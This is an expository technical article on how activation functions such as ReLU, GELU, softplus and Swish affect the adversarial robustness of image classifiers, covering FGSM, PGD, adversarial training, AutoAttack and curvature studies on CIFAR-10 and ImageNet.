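# Activation functions, sparse activations and the adversarial robustness of image classifiers

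## How a small perturbation passes through a rectifier, and how robustness is measured

An image classifier takes an array of pixel values, computes a score for each class, and returns the class with the highest score. A neural network computes these scores through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, called the pre-activation, using weights learned in training. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, to that sum. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), or rectifier, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. Without a nonlinear activation function, the layers together would compute only a single linear map.

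Someone who knows the details of an image classifier can compute a change to an image that is too small for a person to notice but makes the classifier misclassify it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this to the classifier GoogLeNet by changing pixel values by about the smallest step in an 8-bit encoding.

How much the activation function affects this weakness depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines a successful adversarial perturbation of an image x as a vector δ, from a permitted set, for which the network's answer on x + δ differs from the correct label of x. The permitted set usually contains every δ that changes no pixel value by more than a budget ε (an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε). On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, the standard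 budget is 8/255, so each of an image's 3,072 values can change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, it is 4/255. The attacker knows the whole network, including its weights. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly for every permitted δ, and clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when δ = 0. Croce and colleagues call this kind of robustness necessary but not sufficient, since real attackers can also rotate or recolour an image.

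### The standard activation functions

Write z for the pre-activation. Five functions come up again and again in this literature.

| Activation | Formula | Output at very negative z | Steepest slope | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | exactly 0 | 1 | 0, except at the corner z = 0, where it is undefined |
| Leaky ReLU | z if z > 0, otherwise cz, with c small (say 0.01) | cz | 1 | as for ReLU |
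| Softplus | (1/α) ln(1 + e^(αz)) | just above 0 | approaches 1 | α/4 |
| Swish (SiLU when α = 1) | z / (1 + e^(−αz)) | just below 0 | about 1.10 | α/2 |
| GELU | zΦ(z) | just below 0 | about 1.13 | about 0.80 |

Curvature here means the largest absolute value of the second derivative. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) vary this quantity in their experiments in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*. Raising α sharpens the bend in softplus and Swish and brings both closer to ReLU. *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017) describes the automated search that produced Swish, although *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) credits Elfwing and colleagues with the α = 1 version.

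*Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) starts from a unit that multiplies its pre-activation z by one with probability Φ(z) and by zero otherwise, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. GELU is the average output of this unit, zΦ(z). A survey, *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024), describes ReLU as z times a switch that jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, and GELU as the same product with the gradual Φ(z) in place of the switch. The GELU entries in the table follow from the derivatives in *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020). The slope is Φ(z) + zφ(z) and the second derivative is φ(z)(2 − z²), where φ is the standard normal density.

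GELU and Swish are smoother than ReLU but have a larger maximum slope. Neither stays at exactly zero across any range of inputs, so a network built from them has no strictly inactive units.

### Linear while the same units stay active

Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a single output,

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

where wⱼ holds the input weights of unit j, bⱼ is its bias and aⱼ its output weight. At a given image some pre-activations are positive. Call those units active. An active unit contributes aⱼ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) and an inactive one contributes nothing, so near that image

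f(x) = Σ over active j of aⱼ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

This is a linear function of x plus a constant, and it doesn't change until some pre-activation switches sign. The same is true of deeper networks, because each ReLU layer multiplies its pre-activations by a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. As long as those matrices stay fixed, the whole network multiplies x by a product of fixed matrices and adds a constant.

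Let v be the sum of aⱼwⱼ over the active units, which is also the gradient of the output with respect to the image. As long as no unit switches on or off, a perturbation δ changes the output by v·δ. If no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, the largest possible change is ε‖v‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. An attacker achieves this by moving every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of the matching entry of v.

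Suppose a network has two input pixels and three units with weights w₁ = (1, 1), w₂ = (1, −1) and w₃ = (−1, 1), zero biases and every aⱼ = 1. For the image x = (0.5, 0.2), the pre-activations are 0.7, 0.3 and −0.3. Units 1 and 2 are active, so the output is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0 and the gradient is (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0). With ε = 0.1, the attacker can lower the output by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 by darkening the first pixel to 0.4. The formula is exact here because changing each pixel by at most 0.1 shifts a pre-activation by at most 0.2, and all three pre-activations are at least 0.3 from zero, so no unit switches on or off.

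The damage is modest with two pixels, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that it grows with the number of pixels, because the budget applies to each pixel separately while the effects add up. If the entries of v have average size m, a worst-case perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255 moves the output by about 3,072 × 8/255 × m, or 96m. Random noise of the same size per pixel mostly cancels out and typically moves the output by less than 2m when the entries are of similar size. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and counted ReLU among the components that designers had made nearly linear on purpose to ease training.

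The linear account holds only while the set of active units stays the same. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their adversarial versions usually lie in different linear regions, and that a network is less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. This is evidence against the claim that one linear piece explains the whole failure. The formula still holds locally, but ε‖v‖₁ becomes an estimate when the perturbation budget is large enough to switch units on or off.

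### Attacks and adversarial training

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, turns the worst-case argument into an attack. It computes the gradient of the training loss L with respect to the image once, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

The FGSM step is the most harmful permitted perturbation for a linear model, but it may not be for a network whose units switch on or off. Suppose the output of the three-unit network is the score of the correct class, which the attacker wants to lower, and let ε = 0.4. The gradient at x is (2, 0), so FGSM lowers only the first pixel, to 0.1. This switches unit 2 off and unit 3 on, and the output drops by 0.6 to 0.4. The gradient there is (0, 2), so a further step would lower the second pixel instead. At (0.1, 0.1) the output is 0.2, a total drop of 0.8,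 which is the largest that any permitted perturbation can cause.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated steps, typically between 7 and 100. At each step, it computes the gradient, moves the input a short distance along the gradient's sign, and clips the result back into the permitted set if it falls outside.

Adversarial training uses the same attacks to build a defence. In Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), each training step takes a small batch of images, computes adversarial versions of half of them against the current network, and updates the weights on the mixture. Training against one attack may not protect against another. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on perturbations from a one-step method, and at a budget of 8 pixel steps it correctly classified 74.5% of images perturbed by that kind of attack. Against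 an iterative attack with the same budget, its accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for a network with no adversarial training.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set the problem out as a contest between two optimisations:

minimise over the weights θ the average, over training images, of [ the maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

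The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization trains the network against it. During training, seven PGD steps from a random starting point approximated the inner maximum. The resulting CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

Mądry and colleagues justified adversarial training with Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient computed at the worst-case perturbation is also a valid direction for improving the weights. The theorem requires a continuously differentiable function. They acknowledged that ReLU breaks this condition and relied instead on the observation that the training loss still fell.

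### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The falling figures for that one network illustrate the main difficulty in measuring robustness. Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers run an attack and count the images the network still classifies correctly. This count gives only an upper bound, because a stronger attack might cause more errors, and a weak attack therefore makes a defence look more robust than it is.

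Gradient masking can make a defence look much more robust than it is. It occurs when the defence's gradients misdirect or stall an attack although adversarial inputs still exist. For example, the gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, approaches zero as the network's probability for the correct class approaches one, and computer arithmetic then rounds it to zero. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) examined a published CIFAR-10 defence for which nearly every entry of the input gradient was zero. They divided its class scores by a constant, which does not change the network's predictions. PGD, which had been ineffective, then found far more adversarial inputs.

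Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the previous ones. The first two are versions of PGD that start with a large step and halve it when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy and the other uses a loss that does not change when the network's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and queries the network up to 5,000 times. None of the attacks needs tuning by the user. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not a definitive one.

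Papers still report results under several attacks. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) gives results under FGSM, PGD with 20 and with 100 steps, the Carlini–Wagner attack (which works on the gap between class scores) and AutoAttack. Robust accuracy under PGD with 20 steps is a different quantity from robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so results can be compared only if they use the same attack at the same budget.

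RobustBench is the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built around AutoAttack. It excludes networks whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, networks with random components and networks that solve an optimisation problem for each image, on the grounds that these features usually defeat the standard attacks without adding much real robustness. The zero-gradient rule would exclude a network whose activation functions were all step functions.

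In an early RobustBench ranking, from 2020, an ordinarily trained network had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at 8/255. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 44.04% robust accuracy, a little below its twenty-step PGD figure. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 98 robust models on the CIFAR-10 list at this budget, with means of 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy. The best of them, a very large network fitted with MeanSparse, reached 93.6% and 75.28%. Smaller networks remain far below that. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% robust accuracy for a ResNet-18, a standard small network, under a low-compute form of adversarial training, 0.46 points above the strongest published method of the same kind. Claims about activation functions have to be judged in light of these differences.

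### Where an activation function can act

For any activation σ, the gradient of the one-layer network is the sum over all units of aⱼ σ′(zⱼ) wⱼ, the output weight times the slope times the input weights. ReLU is the case in which every slope is 0 or 1. With the weights held fixed, an activation affects sensitivity through its slopes at the image and at the points within the attacker's reach. The three-unit network, with ε again set to 0.1, shows how easily a change to those slopes can help less than expected.

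Halving the slope of every unit halves the worst drop from 0.2 to 0.1, but it also halves the output from 1.0 to 0.5, and a following layer with doubled weights restores both. A gentler slope helps only if something also keeps the weights from growing, which is the idea behind Lipschitz-constrained networks. Replacing ReLU with GELU changes the gradient from (2, 0) to roughly (1.44, 0.51). Both pixels now affect the output, but the worst drop is 0.195 to first order, almost the same as the 0.2 with ReLU.

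An upper bound on each unit's output acts differently, because a unit at its ceiling doesn't respond to small changes. If each unit is capped at 0.2, both active units sit at the ceiling, so the output is 0.4 and the gradient is zero. FGSM therefore leaves the image unchanged. But at the image (0.4, 0.3), which is within the budget, unit 2 falls below its ceiling and the output drops to 0.3. The cap therefore halves the worst drop from 0.2 to 0.1, although the drop rises from a fifth to a quarter of the output. Because FGSM would have put the drop at zero, some of the apparent gain is gradient masking.

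A threshold acts on the lower end of the activation function. If we subtract 0.4 from every pre-activation before the ReLU, unit 3 needs a push of more than 0.7 to switch on, instead of 0.3, and unit 2 goes silent too. Only unit 1 stays active. The gradient is then (1, 1) and the worst drop is still 0.2, but the output has shrunk to 0.3. Having fewer active units leaves fewer terms in the gradient, but that did not reduce the worst drop here because the terms had been partly cancelling each other. The example was set up to show this, since all three weight vectors have an ℓ1 norm of 2. In a trained network, the outcome depends on the weights.

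The word "sparse" needs care for the same reason. Activation sparsity means that only a small share of units have a nonzero output for a given image. Weight sparsity means that many of the weights are zero, regardless of the image. A sparse input gradient has many zero entries, so small changes to the corresponding pixels do not change the output. A network can have one of these properties without the others. The original three-unit network has no zero weights and two of its three units are active, yet half of its input gradient is zero because the second pixel's effects through units 1 and 2 cancel. Raising the threshold made the activations sparser but the input gradient denser. The defence that Croce and Hein rescaled had an extremely sparse input gradient because of rounding.

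The analysis so far holds the weights fixed, but they depend on training. Adversarial training computes gradients through the activation function twice, once to construct the perturbation and once to update the weights. ReLU's slope jumps between 0 and 1 at zero, so two nearly identical images can yield quite different gradients if a pre-activation lies close to zero. Rounding ReLU's corner at zero removes this jump and restores one of the conditions of Danskin's theorem. The choice of activation may therefore affect robustness more through the weights that adversarial training can reach than through its effect on a perturbation in the finished network.

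## The case for smooth activations in adversarial training

The claim that ReLU's corner harms adversarial training dates from *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020). Researchers commonly believed at the time that a network could become more robust only by growing larger or losing clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues argued that changing the activation function could raise robustness without either. Because ReLU's slope jumps at zero, the gradient at an image carries no information about units that are about to switch on or off. They expected this to harm both the attack step, which constructs the perturbations, and the weight update.

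The three-unit network with two input pixels shows how ReLU's gradient can weaken the attack step. At the image (0.5, 0.2) with ε = 0.4, the gradient was (2, 0), so FGSM left the second pixel unchanged and lowered the output by 0.6, when a drop of 0.8 was possible. Suppose the attacker keeps ReLU in the network but computes the gradient with the slope of softplus at α = 10, which rises gradually from 0 to 1. The slopes of the three units are then about 0.999, 0.953 and 0.047 instead of 1, 1 and 0, and the gradient becomes (1.90, 0.09). Because the second entry is now positive, FGSM darkens both pixels, the first to 0.1 and the second to 0, the minimum value. This single step lowers the output to 0.2, the full drop of 0.8, because softplus gives intermediate slopes to the two units that are close to switching.

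### Smoothing one step at a time

Xie and colleagues used the same technique to test the two steps separately. They trained ResNet-50, a standard medium-sized classifier, on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), using one PGD step to compute each perturbation, with a budget of 4/255. Every network used ReLU to compute its outputs, but in some runs they substituted the softplus slope when computing the gradient for the attack, the weight update, or both. They then attacked the trained networks with 200 PGD steps.

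| Gradient smoothed during training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.8 | 33.0 |
| Attack only | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| Weight update only | 69.4 | 35.8 |
| Both | 68.9 | 36.9 |

All four finished networks are ordinary ReLU networks, so they differ only in their weights. Smoothing the attack gradient made the network more robust but slightly less accurate on clean images, which is the usual effect of harder training examples. As a check, Xie and colleagues smoothed the gradients in a single-step attack on finished networks. This lowered accuracy under attack from 16.9% to 12.9% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, and from 48.7% to 48.0% for an adversarially trained one. Smoothing the weight update improved clean and robust accuracy, and lowered the training loss from 2.71 to 2.59.

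More computation can partly fix the attack step. With two PGD steps per perturbation instead of one, the ReLU network gained 0.6 points of robust accuracy and lost 0.1 points of clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues found no equivalent fix for the weight update. When they doubled the training time, the training loss fell to 2.62 and clean accuracy rose by 2.6 points, but robust accuracy fell by 1.8 points.

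### Replacing ReLU throughout

The gains were larger when Xie and colleagues used a smooth function for the outputs as well as the gradients. ResNet-50 reached 38.7% robust accuracy with softplus at α = 10 and 42.3% with SiLU, compared with 33.0% for ReLU. SiLU also raised clean accuracy by 0.9 points. EfficientNet-L1, a much larger network, reached 82.2% clean and 58.6% robust accuracy with SiLU. Its robust accuracy was 11.6 points higher than the best earlier ImageNet result. However, the earlier network already used softplus, and much of the improvement came from the stronger architecture.

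Smooth functions usually differ from ReLU in another way too, since they give nonzero outputs for negative inputs. To rule this out as the cause, Xie and colleagues designed SmoothReLU, which is zero for negative x and

x − (1/α) ln(αx + 1)

for positive x. Its slope, αx/(1 + αx), climbs continuously from 0 towards 1. ResNet-50 reached 40.3% robust accuracy with it, so most of the gain remained when the negative side was flat.

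They also tested the reverse by adding a corner to a smooth function. The exponential linear unit (ELU) equals x for positive inputs and α(eˣ − 1) for negative ones, and its slope is continuous only when α = 1. Raising α to 2 cut robust accuracy from 41.1% to 33.2%. A variant called CELU, which uses α(e^(x/α) − 1) for negative inputs, has a continuous slope for every α and lost only 0.5 points at α = 2. Both functions level off at −α for very negative inputs, so the depth of the negative side can't explain the difference. But ELU at α = 2 also has a slope of 2 just below zero, twice the steepest slope of CELU, which may account for some of the drop.

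Cihang Xie and Alan Yuille, two of the researchers behind this work, soon co-wrote a second study that found a similar gain while investigating another question. Earlier studies had found vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, more robust than convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that these studies had compared networks of different sizes with different training. They compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, after training both adversarially on ImageNet. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, DeiT-S had 35.50% robust accuracy and ResNet-50 26.41%.

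Bai and colleagues then tried to transfer parts of the transformer's recipe to ResNet-50. The transformer's optimiser made adversarial training collapse, and its strong data augmentation made training unstable. Replacing ReLU with GELU, the transformer's activation function, and changing nothing else raised ResNet-50 to 35.51%, which closed the gap with the transformer.

Their figures also help address a doubt about the earlier ImageNet results, which rested on PGD alone. GELU's advantage was 8.0 points under 100-step PGD and 9.1 points under AutoAttack, which doesn't rely on gradients alone. The advantage should have shrunk under AutoAttack if GELU had merely made the network harder for gradient-based attacks to break. But GELU gave no protection by itself, since after ordinary training DeiT-S had 0% robust accuracy at the same budget, just like the ReLU version of ResNet-50.

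### CIFAR-10 and robust overfitting

The results on CIFAR-10 were less consistent. Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with single-step perturbations at 8/255 and evaluated it with AutoAttack. Softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 points and GELU beat it by 0.7, but ELU and SiLU, their best function on ImageNet, did significantly worse than ReLU. They suggested that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is very sensitive to its settings, but left the question open. A more specific cause may be that the SiLU and ELU networks had trouble fitting the training data, since their error on the training images was higher than with ReLU, by 4.1 points for SiLU and 10.6 points for ELU.

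*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2021) addresses the opposite problem, fitting the training data too closely. During adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. Rice and colleagues documented this robust overfitting in 2020 and found that no standard regularisation method worked better than stopping training early.

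Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs with ten-step PGD and compared activation functions of different curvature. On CIFAR-10, the ReLU network finished with 82.5% robust accuracy on training images and 49.3% on test images, a gap of 33 points. The SiLU network finished with 56.2% and 48.9%, a gap of 7 points. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the SiLU network finished with 24.3% robust accuracy on test images, compared with 18.8% for ReLU.

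When each network was instead stopped at its best point on held-out images, ReLU scored 51.1% on CIFAR-10 and SiLU 49.4%, and on CIFAR-100 the two were level at about 26%. Low curvature prevented the late decline but did not raise the peak. It also let training run to the end, which usually improves clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the fully trained SiLU network had 52.7% clean accuracy, compared with 51.1% for the ReLU network stopped early.

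Singla and colleagues offered a mathematical reason to expect that curvature matters, which they described as an intuition and not a proof. For a two-layer network f(x) = w₂ᵀσ(W₁x), the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the image is

W₁ᵀ diag(σ″(W₁x) ⊙ w₂) W₁,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Larger values of σ″ tend to make this matrix larger. Now take an image that the network classifies correctly by a margin c, where the output has a gradient of length g and the matrix has largest eigenvalue ν. If a second-order approximation of the network is accurate, the shortest perturbation that changes the answer has a Euclidean length of at least

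(g/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

With c = g = 1, this bound is close to 1 when ν is near 0 and falls to 0.5 when ν = 4. High curvature allows the output to reach the decision boundary sooner than the gradient alone would suggest. Singla and colleagues confirmed that ν was larger in trained networks whose activation functions had higher curvature.

This argument holds the margin and the gradient fixed, but training with a different activation changes both. It also gives no prediction for ReLU, whose second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner.

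Other experiments by Singla and colleagues suggest that smoothness doesn't control overfitting. Leaky ReLU, with slope k for negative inputs, has a corner at zero for every k below 1. Raising k from 0 to 0.5 shrank the gap between training and test accuracy from 33 points to 4, while test accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 49.6%. LiSHT, defined as x·tanh(x), is smooth, yet had a gap of 45 points and a lower final test accuracy than ReLU.

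For Leaky ReLU, Singla and colleagues used the change in slope at the corner, 1 − k, as an approximate curvature, but this is a different quantity from the peak of the second derivative. In softplus and Swish, the slope always changes by 1 in total, from 0 at the far left to 1 at the far right, and α only sets the width of the range over which this change occurs. Leaky ReLU's slope changes by less than 1, but all at a single point, so its peak curvature is infinite for every k below 1. LiSHT's slope runs from −1 to 1, a total change of 2. All of these results are consistent with the idea that overfitting lessens as the activation gets closer to a straight line over the range of pre-activations the network produces.

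### Which part of the curve matters

A rectifier can differ from ReLU for negative inputs, near zero, or for positive inputs. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, examined these regions with six families of functions, each with one adjustable parameter. They first tested networks with standard training against weak attacks, since such networks have no robustness to strong ones. Functions with positive outputs for negative inputs did best, a sharp but finite bend near zero helped, and changes for positive inputs had no consistent effect.

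Dai and colleagues repeated the test in the 2022 published version of their paper, using adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The result for negative inputs reversed, and robust accuracy, which ranged from about 44% to 48%, was highest when the output was zero, as in ReLU. For positive inputs, growth slightly faster than linear now improved robust accuracy. Only the result near zero held up. Softplus at α = 1 reached about 44%, SiLU about 47.5% and ReLU about 48%, while Swish with a sharper bend exceeded 49% before declining as its shape approached that of ReLU. The reversal is a good reason to distrust conclusions about activation functions drawn from networks without adversarial training.

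Dai and colleagues also made the shape itself trainable, with one set of shape parameters for the whole network. Their own design, PSSiLU, is

x(s(αx) − β)/(1 − β), where s(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

Here α controls the sharpness of the bend and β the slope on the negative side. The benefit was small when CIFAR-10 was the only training data. In the 2022 figures, ResNet-18 had 48.46% robust accuracy with ReLU, 49.64% with Swish and a learned α, and 49.27% with PSSiLU. On WideResNet-28-10, which has over 25 million more parameters than ResNet-18, PSSiLU was half a percentage point less robust than ReLU.

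The benefit grew when Dai and colleagues added six million synthetic images to the training data. PSSiLU led ReLU by 4.5 points on ResNet-18 (58.21% against 53.67%) and by 2.7 points on WideResNet-28-10 (61.96% against 59.27%). The WideResNet-28-10 result was the best in its RobustBench category at the time. They concluded that learnable activation shapes let a network fit its training data more closely, and that such a network needs extra data to avoid overfitting.

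Training doesn't necessarily find the most robust shape. When Dai and colleagues made the slope k of Leaky ReLU learnable, it settled at a negative value, although zero had been best in their own sweep, and ResNet-18 scored 47.27%, below ReLU. They also added a penalty to keep PSSiLU's β small, and training drove β to zero, where PSSiLU is identical to Swish with a learned α. Yet PSSiLU beat Swish by 3 points on ResNet-18 with the synthetic data. Dai and colleagues attributed this to easier optimisation, which is plausible, but they trained all the networks from the same random seed, so chance may also have contributed.

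The paper's two versions also rank SiLU and ReLU differently. On ResNet-18 without extra data, SiLU led ReLU by 46.78% to 44.58% in the 2021 version but trailed it by 47.41% to 48.46% in the 2022 version. The ReLU network gained almost four points between versions, probably because of a different learning-rate schedule. That gain is larger than most of the differences between activation functions in the same table.

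### Varying the sharpness of the bend

The 2021 studies each tried only a few curvatures. In March 2026, Yu and colleagues published a much finer sweep, using a family of functions from an earlier paper. That paper, *RCR-AF* (2025), combined the family with clipped inputs and justified it through Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels.

The family starts with softplus, and each later function is x times the derivative of the previous one. The derivative of softplus is s(αx), so the second function is x·s(αx), which is Swish. Repeating the step gives the third function in the table below. Each step doubles the second derivative at zero, because if h(x) = x·f′(x), then h″(x) = 2f″(x) + x·f‴(x), and the last term vanishes at x = 0. Yu and colleagues report that all three functions have their highest curvature at zero.

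| Form | Formula | Peak curvature | α for curvature 5 | α for curvature 4 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | (1/α) ln(1 + e^(αx)) | α/4 | 20 | 16 to 40 |
| Swish | x·s(αx) | α/2 | 10 | 8 to 20 |
| Second round | x[s(αx) + αx·s(αx)(1 − s(αx))] | α | 5 | 4 to 10 |

This let Yu and colleagues separate the effect of curvature from that of the particular formula. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for all three forms, with α from 1 to 50 in steps of 1, and measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The three accuracy curves differed widely when plotted against α but nearly coincided when plotted against peak curvature, for curvatures below 15. Robust accuracy rose until the curvature reached about 4, was highest between 4 and 10, and declined beyond that, most steeply for the third form. Softplus reaches a curvature of only 12.5 at α = 50, so the evidence for the decline comes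 mostly from the other two forms.

The best curvature range is 8 to 20 times that of plain SiLU, which has a curvature of 0.5. At a curvature of 7, the three forms reached 54.57%, 54.79% and 54.49% robust accuracy. Under the same training, GELU reached 51.69%, ReLU 51.37%, Mish (another smooth function) 48.75%, SiLU 48.08% and ELU 43.11%. Clean accuracy also improved, from 85.23% with ReLU to 87.24% with the best Swish. The third form needed 2.3 gigabytes of memory in a timing test, compared with 0.73 for ReLU and 0.99 for softplus, and had no advantage to justify the extra memory. Yu and colleagues recommend the other two.

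These networks used DAJAT, a form of adversarial training built around data augmentation. Yu and colleagues repeated the Swish sweep with two other methods: TRADES, which penalises predictions that change under perturbation, and DKL, which modifies a standard measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. The best range was again 4 to 10, as it was for WideResNet-28-10 under TRADES and for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. For the CIFAR-100 results, the text describes all three methods, but the plot's caption mentions only DAJAT.

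Yu and colleagues trained one network per setting, so the accuracy at any single value of α could be off by chance. The overall shape of the curve is more reliable, because neighbouring settings act as rough repeats and the rise and fall recurred in each group of experiments. The margin of about 3 points over GELU is less reliable, because it comes from a curvature of 7, which Yu and colleagues describe as the optimal setting of their family, while the standard functions had no parameter to tune.

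Peak curvature doesn't explain the whole ranking either. ELU's peak curvature is 1, higher than GELU's 0.80, but ELU was by far the least robust function in the comparison. Its output falls to −1 for very negative inputs, while the outputs of GELU and Swish return to zero. This fits Dai and colleagues' 2022 finding that outputs near zero are best for negative inputs.

### Why an intermediate curvature might be best

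Yu and colleagues explain the rise and fall as a trade-off. An activation with too little curvature is nearly linear, so the network can't represent complicated functions. When the curvature is too high, training ends in a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. Earlier studies had linked sharp minima to poor performance on new data.

They derive the link between curvature and sharpness for the squared loss L = ½(f − y)², where y is the target. Let w be the weight from an input x to a hidden unit with pre-activation z and output weight a. In a network with one hidden layer,

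∂²L/∂w² = (a·σ′(z)·x)² + (f − y)·a·σ″(z)·x².

The second term is proportional to the activation's second derivative and to the size of the error. With a = x = 1 and an error of 0.5, the first term at z = 0 is 0.25 for every α, because Swish always has a slope of 0.5 there. The second term is 0.25 for SiLU and 5 for Swish with α = 20. At z = 0.5, the second derivative is still about 0.44 for SiLU but only about −0.007 for Swish with α = 20. A sharp bend therefore produces very large second derivatives for the few units with z near zero, and second derivatives close to zero for the rest. For deeper networks, Yu and colleagues derive a longer formula that sums such terms over every path from the unit towards the output.

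To measure sharpness in real networks, they computed the root mean square of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. This value was lowest for curvatures between 4 and 10 and rose on both sides, which matches the curve for robust accuracy.

The match is suggestive, but the formula doesn't fully explain the measurements. It multiplies the curvature term by the error, and Yu and colleagues measured networks trained in the ordinary way, where errors usually become small, so the product should usually be small too. The formula also doesn't explain why sharpness rises again when curvature drops below 4.

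The claim about limited expressive power needs some qualification too. Softplus with parameter α satisfies

(1/c)·softplus_α(cz) = softplus_(cα)(z),

and the other two forms obey the same rule. A network can therefore reproduce a bend that is ten times sharper by making the weights into a unit ten times larger and the weights out of it ten times smaller. Low curvature doesn't remove any function from the network's reach. What it does is make strongly nonlinear functions more expensive, because they require larger incoming weights, and the usual training recipes penalise large weights and stop after a fixed number of epochs. Clean accuracy under ordinary training did fall when Yu and colleagues lowered the curvature below 4, which is consistent with this version of the explanation.

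### Reconciling low curvature with high curvature

Singla and colleagues recommended low curvature, but Yu and colleagues found that curvatures below 4 reduced robustness. A further experiment by Singla and colleagues resolves most of this conflict. They varied the α of Swish on CIFAR-10 and recorded robust accuracy at the end of training.

| α | Peak curvature | Training images (%) | Test images (%) | Gap (points) |
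|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.0 | 45.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 (SiLU) | 0.5 | 56.2 | 48.9 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 69.7 | 49.6 | 20.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 33.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 89.2 | 50.6 | 38.6 |

In Singla and colleagues' experiments, low curvature gave the smallest gap between training and test accuracy, mainly because accuracy on the training images was so low. Test accuracy was highest at a curvature of 5, inside the range that Yu and colleagues later identified. The two groups' robustness results are therefore consistent, although Singla and colleagues were measuring overfitting.

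In the latest figures from all three groups that tested Swish on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, SiLU scored lower than ReLU and a sharper Swish scored higher than ReLU.

| Study | Attack | ReLU (%) | SiLU (%) | Sharper Swish (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and colleagues | PGD, 20 steps | 49.25 | 48.91 | 50.63 (curvature 5) |
| Dai and colleagues | AutoAttack | 48.46 | 47.41 | 49.64 (learned α) |
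| Yu and colleagues | AutoAttack | 51.37 | 48.08 | 54.79 (curvature 7) |

The groups agree less about the size of the gain over ReLU, which they measured at 1.4, 1.2 and 3.4 points. The gain that Singla and colleagues found shrank to 0.3 points with early stopping. DAJAT may account for part of the spread, since its data augmentation should limit the overfitting that high curvature otherwise encourages. Similarly, Dai and colleagues' learnable activation shapes improved with extra data. Later comparisons, including one by Gowal and colleagues, also gave a more mixed ranking of smooth functions than the first ImageNet results.

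Low curvature is still useful as a regulariser when nothing else restrains overfitting, as the finished CIFAR-100 networks showed. Singla and colleagues found that it could also make up for a narrower network, with a SiLU network at four times the standard width matching a ReLU network at fifteen times. However, very wide ReLU networks matched the best SiLU result, and Singla and colleagues suggested that low curvature may not help at that scale.

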